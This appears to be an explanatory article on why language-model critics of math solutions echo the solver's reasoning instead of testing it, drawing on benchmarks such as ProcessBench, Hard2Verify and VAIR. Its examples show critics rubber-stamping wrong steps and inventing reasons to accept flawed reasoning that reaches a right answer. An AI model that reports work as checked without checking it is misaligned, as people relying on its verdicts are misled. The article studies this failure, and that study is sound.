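# Why language-model critiques of reasoning tend to echo the original solution instead of testing it

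## What does it mean for a critique to echo a solution?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. For problems with several steps, developers usually have the model write out the steps before the answer. These written steps are called a chain of thought. They help because each new token depends on all the text before it, including the steps the model has already written. They also leave a record that someone can check.

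The checker is increasingly a language model too. A model in that role is a critic. The text it writes about a solution is its critique, and its decision about whether a step or the whole solution is correct is its verdict. The critic may be a different model from the solver or the same model checking its own work.

A critique echoes a solution when it restates the reasoning of a step as if that were a check, then approves the step. Critics often do this for the whole solution, going through the steps in order and calling each one correct. The result looks like a review, but it leaves any errors in the solution.

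### The task

The standard critique task comes from *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 model-written solutions to math problems in which human experts marked the errors. The critic receives a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, and must name the earliest wrong step or answer −1 if every step is correct.

One of their cases asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution first recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°, then subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Both steps are fine. The third step claims that cos θ always equals cos(180° − θ), and so replaces 208° with −28°. The experts put the error there. Setting θ to 0 is enough to see it, since the left side is then 1 and the right side −1. (The correct n is 152.)

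The task stops at the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If a solver writes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong number, so it is unclear whether they count as "correct". Zheng and colleagues define error broadly to include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts, and the omission of a condition or justification that the solution needs.

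In Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, the same task appears as a formula:

(c₁, j₁, …, cₖ, jₖ, a) ~ π( · | P, s₁, …, sₙ)

Here P is the problem and s₁ to sₙ are the steps of the solution. The critic π writes a critique c₁ of the first step, then a judgement j₁, which is 1 for correct or −1 for incorrect, and continues until it reaches an incorrect step or the end. The last term, a, is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Everything to the right of the bar is already in the critic's input when it starts writing, so the critic has the whole solution, including the step under review and the steps that follow from it. Each judgement comes after its critique and therefore depends on what the critique contains. The formula doesn't restrict that content, so c₂ could be just a paraphrase of step 2.

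### What people use critics for

One use of a critic is to filter answers. A model answers the same question many times, the critic discards the answers it judges wrong, and the most common remaining answer is selected. Yang and colleagues found that filtering with a poor critic can give worse results than taking the majority answer with no critic.

Critiques are also used to revise solutions. In the usual arrangement, illustrated by the prompts in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the critic writes its feedback and ends with a fixed phrase declaring the solution correct or incorrect. A second prompt then gives the problem, solution and feedback to a model that rewrites the solution. Critics also produce training data. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses model-written verification to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution, usually without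 writing a critique.

Human readers are also in short supply. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) called the release a form of pollution, arguing that human attention is finite and will not keep up with sorting signal from noise. A reader can accept the point about attention without sharing that view of the release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within four days three proofs had been removed and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for frontier mathematics.

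Someone or something has to read a proof written in ordinary prose to check it. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking competition proofs still depends mainly on experts, which does not scale. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many fellow mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. But a critique that reports no errors can read much the same whether the proof was correct or the model did not look for errors.

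### Retracing, re-solving and testing

An example shows how the kinds of checking differ. A shop raises a price of 100 by 20% and later takes 20% off. Step 1 of the solution correctly gives the raised price as 120. Step 2 incorrectly gives the price after the discount as 100, the original price.

An echoing critic writes, without calculating anything, that step 2 takes off the 20% and correctly returns to the original price. Another critic might subtract 20 from 120, get 100, and approve the step. This is retracing, which means checking a step by repeating the solution's method and calculation. The subtraction is correct, but the solution's mistake was choosing 20 as the amount to subtract, and the critic copied that choice. Repeating the subtraction can't reveal the mistake, because 120 − 20 is 100 whether or not 20 was the right amount to take off.

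The step needs a discriminating test, a check whose outcome depends on whether the step is right. Computing 20% of 120 is such a test. The result would be 20 if the step were right, but it is 24, so the reduced price is 96 and the step is wrong.

Retracing a solution does test it for some errors. If the solver had written 120 − 20 = 90, a critic that repeated the subtraction would have caught the mistake. Repeating a calculation finds mistakes in carrying out a method, but not in choosing one.

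A critic can also re-solve the problem, ignoring the solution's steps and then comparing results. Multiplying 100 by 1.2 and then by 0.8 gives 96, not the solution's 100, so the solution must contain an error, but the comparison alone does not locate it. The comparison fails completely if the critic also treats a 20% rise and a 20% fall as cancelling out, because it will then get 100 and approve the solution. That critic copied nothing from the solution and would have written the same thing without seeing step 2, but it still has not tested the step. A check can be independent of the solution's text and still be unable to tell a right step from a wrong one.

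Researchers disagree on whether a critic should re-solve the problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the critic to solve the problem first and use its own solution as the reference. A baseline prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the critic not to write a new full solution and to make "paper checks" instead: whether each algebraic move is legal, whether a proposed root satisfies the equation when substituted, whether the edge cases hold, and whether the conditions of a theorem are met. Most of these are small tests that can distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one. *RealCritic* (2025) uses a screening prompt to flag any critic that solves the problem first and critiques afterwards, because such a critic may never have examined the solution it was given.

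The distinction between repeating and testing also appears in research on how models check their own work while solving a problem. The annotation guide in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts both re-computation and checking a result against the problem's constraints as verification, but lists them separately. Plugging a value back into the equation is an example of the second.

### The first descriptions

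In May 2025, Yang and colleagues reported that the critiques they read from existing models "merely follow and echo the same reasoning process of the original steps" and so reach a verdict too early. As a result, they said, the verdicts are often wrong and the critiques contain little that would help a solver fix mistakes.

They found a milder form of echoing when they made training data for their own critic. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model from 2024, a full solution and told it to examine only one step. Even then, many of the critiques followed the original step's logic and repeated the same or similar calculations, and these critiques were not good at finding errors. The model was retracing the solution more than echoing it, because it did some work but mostly repeated the solver's.

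*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem. It introduces SCRIT, a method for training a model to critique using data it generated itself. In preliminary experiments, the critic often showed what Tang, Li and colleagues call rubber-stamping, "blindly approving incorrect steps without genuine understanding" of the mathematics. They emphasize what the critic fails to understand, so when generating the data, they first showed it a correct solution. Their diagnosis differs slightly from that of Yang and colleagues, who emphasize how little the critic deliberates and trained for longer critiques from several angles.

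Both descriptions are based on reading examples. The papers use words like "often" and "many", and neither counts how many critiques echo the solution. Two groups reached nearly the same description, but both worked mainly with models from the Qwen2.5 family.

### A worked example, and what is wrong with it

Yang and colleagues illustrate the failure with a problem that asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. In Step 1, the solver writes the integers as x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6, so their sum is 4x + 12. In Step 2, the solver sets 4x + 12 = y², rewrites this as 4x = (y − 2)(y + 2) − 8, and concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4.

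The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only echoes step 2. It copies the step almost word for word, then adds that the equation is correctly derived and that the reasoning about divisibility by 4 is correct.

The critic that Yang and colleagues trained writes a much longer critique. It starts from the fact that y² is divisible by 4, so y must be even. Substituting y = 2k gives x = k² − 3, which is an integer whenever k is. The critique concludes that y only has to be even, that the claim about y − 2 and y + 2 is too strong, and that step 2 is wrong. Step 2 is also the step labeled as erroneous. The example is meant to contrast superficial with deliberate critique, and at first sight it does.

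The algebra does not support the objection, however. The problem asks for even integers, so x is even. If x = k² − 3 is even, then k² is odd, so k is odd and can be written as 2m + 1 for some integer m. Then y = 2k = 4m + 2, which makes y − 2 = 4m and y + 2 = 4m + 4. Both are divisible by 4, so the conclusion of step 2 is true. The long critique leaves out the premise that x is even, so it establishes only when x is an integer.

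A solver who followed the correction literally would get the wrong answer. If y only has to be even, the smallest value that makes x positive is y = 4, which gives x = 1 and a sum of 16. But that sum is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, four consecutive odd numbers. The correct answer is 36, from 6 + 8 + 10 + 12.

The label may still be right. Step 2 goes from its equation to its conclusion without using the fact that x is even, and the conclusion does not follow without that fact. Under the standard of Zheng and colleagues, a missing justification can be an error, so an annotator could fairly reject the step for that gap. But the long critique calls the claim false, and the claim is true. The trained critic therefore reached the labelled verdict by a bad argument, while the echoing critic endorsed a true conclusion without checking it.

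A critic could have quickly tested the claim by looking for a counterexample, an even y for which y − 2 is not divisible by 4. The first two candidates, 4 and 8, give x = 1 and x = 13, which the problem excludes because they are odd. A critic that tried them would have had reason to suspect that the claim was true but had not been justified.

A critique can be long and independent of the solution and still fail to test it. The long critique introduced its own variable and followed its own line of reasoning, but it only derived a weaker condition from fewer premises. That derivation would have turned out the same whether or not the stronger condition held, so it did not test the step.

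Sometimes a check is independent only in its wording. In a second example from the same trained critic, the problem is to find the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5, and the solution lists the remainders of 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. The critic works through the four divisions and confirms them. It then presents what it calls a different perspective, which is the same four divisions written with arrows.

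The next step of that solution states the false rule that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². The case n = 0 refutes it, because 1 × 2 is 2 but the remainder of 2² is 4. The critic restates the rule, multiplies 1 by 2 to get 2, marks the result correct, and approves the step. It doesn't compare the 2 with the actual remainder of 4, which would have shown that the rule is false.

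### Why it matters when the verdict is right

Most steps in most solutions are correct, so a critic that approves everything will often be right. The approvals are still uninformative. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A critic that approves all 100 leaves its user where they started, with a 70% chance that an approved solution is correct. A critic that approves 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones passes 63 and 9 respectively, and an approved solution is now correct with a probability of 63/72, or 87.5%. What moves the number is the difference between the two approval rates. An echo that would have come out the same for a wrong step contributes nothing to that difference, however fluent it is and however often it happens to be right. (A model might conceivably detect an error by some process that its critique does not show. In that case the verdict would carry evidence,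 but the critique would not.)

A critique that echoes the solution also hinders whoever has to repair it. Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark, critique its own solutions, and revise those it had rejected. Its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%, because it repaired only four of its 130 wrong solutions and spoiled 13 that had been right. The spoiled solutions came from unfounded objections, which are a different fault from echoing, so the four repairs are more relevant here. Some wrong solutions were never revised because the critic approved them, and others were revised with feedback too thin to use, but the figures don't separate the two groups. With critiques from the trained critic, the same solver repaired 23.

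A model's verdict can also contradict its own critique. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test with the Game of 24, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Shown only expressions that do equal 24, the model calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled 79.1% as correct. In the same work, misleading critiques pushed later attempts away from the right answer, so repeated critique and revision could do worse than the model's first guess.

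A critique can correctly reject a solution without checking its reasoning any better than an echoed approval does. *ScalePRM* lists a correct label with a wrong or incomplete explanation among common verifier errors. Tang and colleagues found critics that approved every intermediate step and then declared the last one incorrect because the final answer did not match a reference they had been shown. In another of their cases, a problem about counting handshakes, the critic named step 2 as the first error, as the human annotators had, but corrected the count to 22 when the right answer was 12.

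## How is echoing measured, and how common is it?

Echoing happens in the text a critic writes, but most benchmarks for critics score only the verdict. These benchmarks are fixed sets of solutions that people have already marked as right or wrong, and a grading program compares the critic's verdict with the human mark. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has critics describe each defect in detail but scores only which steps they flagged. Researchers therefore infer echoing from its expected result, the approval of wrong steps.

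How often critics approve wrong steps is only a loose measure of echoing. Frequent echoing would make critics approve many errors, but so would other failures, such as re-solving the problem and making the solver's mistake again. The measure also misses echoes of correct steps, because those produce correct verdicts.

### Two error rates and one score

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong steps or solutions that a critic approves. The false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that it rejects. Many papers report the complements, so a "true negative rate" of 38% means a false acceptance rate of 62%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a critic can bring either one down to zero by approving everything or rejecting everything.

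Plain accuracy hides the problem. On a set where 80% of the solutions are correct, a critic that approves everything scores 80%. For ProcessBench, the collection of marked solutions described earlier, Zheng and colleagues instead use a score called F1:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A critic that approves everything has 0% accuracy on wrong solutions and 100% on correct ones, so its F1 is 0, while the ordinary average would be 50%.

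Some real critics come close to that. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model built for programming, passed 98.3% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 0.9% of the wrong ones, for an F1 of 1.8. At the same rates, its accuracy on a set with 80% correct solutions would be almost 79%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an F1 of 1.6 on the same problems for the opposite reason. It located 32.0% of the errors but passed only 0.8% of the correct solutions. A low F1 therefore doesn't show that a critic is lenient unless one also looks at a and b.

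The task is to name the first wrong step, so a critic that rejects a wrong solution but blames another step gets no credit toward a. As a result, 1 − a is usually higher than the false acceptance rate.

### What an approval is worth

A formula extends the earlier calculation of an approval's worth to any pair of error rates. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, r the false rejection rate and f the false acceptance rate. Then

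P(correct | approved) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

If 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, a critic that approves 95% of the correct ones and 71% of the wrong ones (the 71% comes from a study of medical images) approves 665 correct solutions and 213 wrong ones. An approved solution then has about a 76% chance (665/878) of being correct, compared with 70% for all solutions.

If the false acceptance rate drops to 20%, the critic approves only 60 wrong solutions, and the probability that an approved solution is correct rises to 665/725, about 92%. Approving more of the correct solutions helps far less. A critic that approved all 700 correct solutions but still approved 71% of the wrong ones would raise the probability to only 77%.

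### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Another model then divided each solution into steps of comparable size, because some solvers started a new paragraph after every equation and others rarely did.

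Three experts with doctoral-level training marked each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in a fourth and then a fifth, and dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Even with a reference solution to consult, the first three experts agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest, and some of its labels may be wrong.

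Experts had to mark the solutions because a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps. Of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer, 51.8% contained an error in their steps, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K.

The first results, from December 2024, are now out of date. GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 87.9. The best process reward model reached 56.5. The score combines the share of correct solutions a critic passes with the share of errors it locates. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and o1-mini passed almost the same share of correct solutions (90.9% and 91.7%), but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 36.6% of the errors and o1-mini located 74.8%. GPT-4o was less lenient and failed to pass about a third of the correct solutions in the same set.

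Researchers still use ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses it to test process reward models, and *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses it to test small open critics. But no frontier model of 2026 appears to have a published score on it. Wang and colleagues left ProcessBench out because its solutions are much shorter than those in newer benchmarks.

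### Harder tests and newer critics

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor built from 80 recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and 52 annotators spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended answer, so a critic can't rely on remembering the final answer.

On this benchmark, GPT-5 approved 21% of the wrong steps and rejected 6% of the correct ones. The weaker critics approved most steps, whether correct or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 56% of the wrong steps, GPT-4.1 86% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 90%, and none of these three rejected more than 3% of the correct steps.

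These numbers are somewhat inflated because a step that reasons validly from an earlier mistake is still marked wrong. The average solution has 3.9 wrong steps, so missing one early error may count as several false acceptances. Pandit and colleagues also scored whole solutions, treating a solution as rejected if the critic rejected any step. The false acceptance rate then falls to 6% for GPT-5 and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4, but it is still 84% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

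Locating the error is harder than rejecting the solution. When the prompt asked for the first wrong step, GPT-5 identified it correctly in 63% of the flawed solutions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did so in 1.3%, and its F1 was 2.5. The same model had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, which shows that a good score on easier material can be a poor predictor of performance on harder material.

Pandit and colleagues also read some of the critiques. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, marked the step correct and didn't mention the unfounded generalization. In another, the solver split a proof into cases and left one out. The same critic approved that proof too.

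Wang and colleagues ran newer models on the same benchmark. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as the 85.8 that Pandit and colleagues had reported for GPT-5. These scores apply the F1 formula to single steps, with a as the share of wrong steps that the critic rejects. With a longer prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6, which missed 37.5% of the wrong steps, scored 73.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, well below the 83.1 of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original study, but I would hesitate to conclude that it is the worse critic.

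The longer prompt told critics to drop any objection that was not specific enough, which may well suppress real findings along with vague ones.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-2026 models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. The last column applies the formula for the worth of an approval, again assuming 70% of proofs are valid.

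| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection | Chance that an approved proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 78% |

An approval from Claude Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that a proof is valid, even though the model writes proofs well. GPT-5.5's approvals are more trustworthy, but it rejects a fifth of the valid proofs. Kong and colleagues examined 95 of its false rejections and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real gap. Two thirds of the invalid proofs it approved contained reasoning errors, and most of the rest were incomplete or otherwise badly structured.

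These rates are probably worse than a critic's would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times, kept those on which its verdicts varied, and removed the easy ones.

### What makes errors harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* examines the problem, the solver and the critic separately. Fifteen models solved problems in math, general knowledge and language reasoning, and each then judged solutions from all 15. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct, so the study can't detect bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

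Harder problems made critics reject more correct solutions, but had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they approved. The case studies suggest the extra rejections occurred because critics often worked out their own answer to compare with the solution, and on hard problems that answer was more often wrong. These rejections are errors in re-solving the problem rather than examples of echoing.

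The solver's strength mattered most for false acceptance. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct approved 32% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the stronger solver wasn't just failing on harder problems. In the examples, weak solvers contradicted themselves, while strong solvers made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. A critic that follows such a solution step by step finds no contradictions after the mistake.

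Old false acceptance rates may not hold for newer models. The solvers in ProcessBench were open models from 2024, and a critic that catches their errors may miss those of a newer model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also reports that critics tend to accept solutions that resemble their own.

Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging solutions, but only up to a point. On hard math problems in *Variation in Verification*, the average of a critic's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones levelled off around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kong and colleagues compared proving and judging on 31 shared problems. Across 11 models, better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more of the valid ones, so proving ability predicted the combined score poorly.

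*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) questions the common assumption that checking is easier than solving. Across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed local errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit judging criteria improved their accuracy.

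Missed local errors are a closer measure of echoing than a general false acceptance rate. If a critic approves both a solution and a copy with an error added to one step, its check of that step failed to distinguish the correct version from the wrong one, however thorough it sounds.

*Hard2Verify*, by contrast, seems to show that checking is easier than solving, but its comparison favors the critic. When its three solvers judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as grounds for some optimism. However, a critic that approves every step agrees with the human marks on exactly the steps that are correct, so its two shares are equal. To judge a higher share correctly than it wrote correctly, a critic needs to catch only a few errors without rejecting many good steps.

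### Scoring the critique itself

A few studies have tried to grade what the critic wrote. *RealCritic* begins with a human check of critiques from CriticBench, an older benchmark that treats a critique as good if its verdict is right. The verdict was right for 81.3% of the critiques. Evaluators judged 68% of those to be of high quality, compared with 78% of the critiques with a wrong verdict, so a right verdict did not indicate a good critique in that sample.

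*RealCritic* therefore judges a critique by the correction it leads to. The critic reads a solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and gets credit if the corrected answer is right. About half of the original solutions are already correct, so a critic that approved every solution would score about 50%. Over eight sets of problems, GPT-4o averaged 55.1% and o1-mini 65.6%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 26.8%, much worse than if it had approved every solution.

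This measure catches a critique that echoes a wrong solution, because the answer stays wrong, but it gives full credit to one that echoes a correct solution. A critic can also reach a right correction by solving the problem afresh, without using the critique. *RealCritic* screens for critics that do this openly, but a good score still depends partly on skill at solving problems.

Wang and colleagues tried to isolate what the text of a critique adds. They took 877 competition-problem solutions that a panel of critics had flagged and had the original solver try again. The solver got 71.2% right when given only the numbers of the suspect steps, and 76.2% when also given descriptions of what was wrong and how serious each defect was. It repaired 146 of the 372 wrong solutions without the descriptions and 181 with them. The descriptions therefore added some useful information beyond the location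 of the suspect steps, but many of the repairs evidently didn't depend on them.

Kong and colleagues used another model to compare the reasons in each critique with the experts' analysis. Experts agreed with that model's grading 96.7% of the time. When rejections counted only if their reasons were sound, the average share of invalid proofs that critics rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell by only 2.9 points. That model rejected few invalid proofs, but usually for sound reasons.

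Scores on valid proofs hardly changed, with GPT-5.5 staying at 78.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.0%. The method is good at exposing bad rejections, but it may miss echoing, which is a fault of approvals. When a proof has no fatal error, the experts' analysis gives the grader few grounds for faulting an approval, so a critique that only retold the proof could probably pass.

None of these studies measures how much of a critique's wording comes from the solution, and none has people label each check as a restatement or a test. Yang and colleagues did not count echoes either. Much evidence shows that critics approve wrong steps, at rates from about a fifth to nine tenths on hard mathematics, but there is no figure for how often they do so by echoing.

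Counting the words a critique shares with the solution would not reliably show whether it is an echo, either. A careful critic has to quote a step before testing it, so its critique may share many words with the solution. The critic that divided the powers of 2 by 5 and then wrote out the same divisions with arrows would look more original than it was. To label a check correctly, an annotator would have to consider what the critic would have found if the step had been wrong.

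## Why do strong reasoning models approve bad steps that reach the right answer?

A critic can often judge a solution correctly without examining its steps. Wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer, so a critic that is good at math can solve the problem itself and compare answers. This fails when a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a set of such solutions and gave them to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models could solve nearly all the problems, yet they approved many of the bad solutions.

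### Damaged reasoning, correct answers

Sun and colleagues took sound solutions to math problems and damaged them in four ways. A problem from their grading instructions can illustrate all four. Half of a class of 24 students are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. A sound solution finds 12 readers and 8 players, adds them to get 20, and subtracts 20 from 24 to get 4 students doing homework.

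- Missing premise: the problem omits a fact, such as the class size, that the solution still uses.
- Shuffled steps: the solution subtracts 20 from 24 before working out where the 20 comes from.
- Missing step: the solution leaves out an essential step, such as the calculation of the 8 players.
- Circular argument: the solution asserts that the answer must be 4 because 4 is the number that fits.

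The resulting dataset, VAIR (for "valid answer, invalid reasoning"), has 1,001 solutions, split almost evenly among the four types. Sun and colleagues checked them by hand and also made two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contains the original sound solutions, and the other contains solutions with both wrong reasoning and wrong answers.

Critics graded each solution from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six graded examples. A 3 meant no flaws, so a critic got credit on a damaged solution for any lower grade. This scoring is generous because a critic that missed the planted flaw still got credit if it deducted a point for something else.

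### What the models and the people approved

The nine reasoning models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, each solved at least 94.7% of the problems. On the control sets, they approved at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. But OpenAI's o1 rejected only 25.2% of the damaged solutions, and GPT 5 rejected 51.6%. Newer models did better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, at 83.4%. Even Claude Fable 5 still accepted 16.6% of the damaged solutions, although the problems were mostly easy for it.

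The models caught most of the circular arguments, but many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. They wrote more tokens when grading damaged solutions than when solving problems, so lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the errors.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the wrong-answer controls were easy to catch because critics recognized the style of the language model that had written them. The researchers had that model write 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the originals. The five models they retested still caught between 89% and almost 100% of the new solutions.

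For comparison, 195 American adults each solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. Sun and colleagues conclude that people evaluate reasoning almost as well as they produce it, while models evaluate it much less well than they produce it.

But the gap is small partly because the participants solved fewer problems. They approved 25.5% of the damaged solutions and rejected 16.9% of the sound ones. Claude Fable 5 made fewer errors of both kinds, on a set that included harder problems. The best models now judge reasoning at least as well as these participants did, but they are still clearly worse at judging reasoning than at solving problems.

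### How the critics reached their verdicts

Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the critics' chains of thought. It first labelled each critic's workflow. In independent solving, the critic re-solves the problem and compares its answer with the solution's. In step tracing, it goes through the solution line by line, which could mean anything from echoing it to testing each step.

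The second label described how the critic handled the flaw: blind endorsement if it missed the flaw completely, forced rationalization if it noticed something odd but invented a reason to accept it, and strict rejection if it identified and penalized the flaw. On damaged solutions, critics often solved the problem independently and then endorsed or rationalized the bad reasoning. Rationalization largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues call this pattern answer confirmation bias, because a right answer makes the critic more likely to accept the reasoning that leads to it.

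In one of their examples, Jeff has 60 matchbox vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. The damaged solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that the number must be 20, because 20 is the unique integer that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars.

The critic, OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra, credited the student with an explanation equivalent to t + 2t = 60. It solved that equation to get t = 20, confirmed that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles, and gave full marks. It treated the invented principles as a matter of style. Haiku labelled this step tracing with forced rationalization and noted that the student never wrote the equation.

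The critic had some basis for the equation, since the student stated the condition in words and 20 satisfies it. But the student never explained how to find 20 or why no other number would work. The critic supplied that derivation and graded it as the student's. Its calculation would have been the same whatever argument the student gave for 20, so it tested only the answer.

Haiku's labels are rough. Sun and colleagues labelled 100 chains of thought by hand and agreed with Haiku on 73% of the workflows and 75% of the justifications. Haiku labelled 47 of the 100 as independent solving, but the human labels matched in only 29 of those cases, so Haiku may overstate how common independent solving is. For some commercial models, Haiku also had only a summary of the reasoning to label.

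Haiku's instructions made the categories even less clear by defining independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer, and then glossing over the student's steps. A critic that solved the problem first and then examined every step would fit neither workflow.

### Why matching the answer is not enough

Re-solving a problem keeps the critic from following the solution's text, but comparing the two answers doesn't distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. Suppose a critic approves every solution whose answer matches its own. If it solves 95% of problems correctly, it approves 95% of the sound solutions and also 95% of the unsound ones that reach the right answer. Because the two rates are equal, an approval adds no information about the reasoning. A better solver wouldn't help, because both rates would rise together.

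Solutions that reach the right answer through bad steps also occur naturally, and make up about half of the right-answer solutions to ProcessBench's hardest problems. The difficulty is unavoidable with proofs, because the problem usually states the conclusion and every complete attempt ends with it, so a critic has no separate answer to compare.

The better models in the study rejected around 80% of the damaged solutions, so they must have done more than match answers. Answer matching also can't easily explain why critics approved solutions with a missing premise, because a critic that tried to solve such a problem by itself should have found that it lacked a necessary fact. The critic may have taken the fact from the solution, or remembered it from the original problem, since many of the source problems have been public since 2021.

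Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found that models readily accept facts they can use. One problem gave no prices. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it had no financial information. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the same model calculated a total of $42. Madiraju notes that it can be reasonable to accept a premise from the person asking. This justification is weaker for a critic, because the unsupported fact is part of the solution it is supposed to check.

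### What the probes detected

A critique may not reveal how a model reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also looked inside four open models. Each layer of a model represents every token of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether the reasoning was valid.

Sun and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of the solution, just before it began its critique. They trained one probe to distinguish sound solutions that the model had approved from damaged solutions that it had rejected. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, this probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of the same kinds. On damaged solutions that the model had approved, the probe was right less than half the time. A probe that was also trained on those solutions still did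 little better than chance on them. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning.

A simpler explanation for the first probe's failure is that it may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was valid. In the probe's training examples, the model approved all the sound solutions and no others. A probe that predicted the verdict would classify the wrongly approved solutions as valid and score below chance on them.

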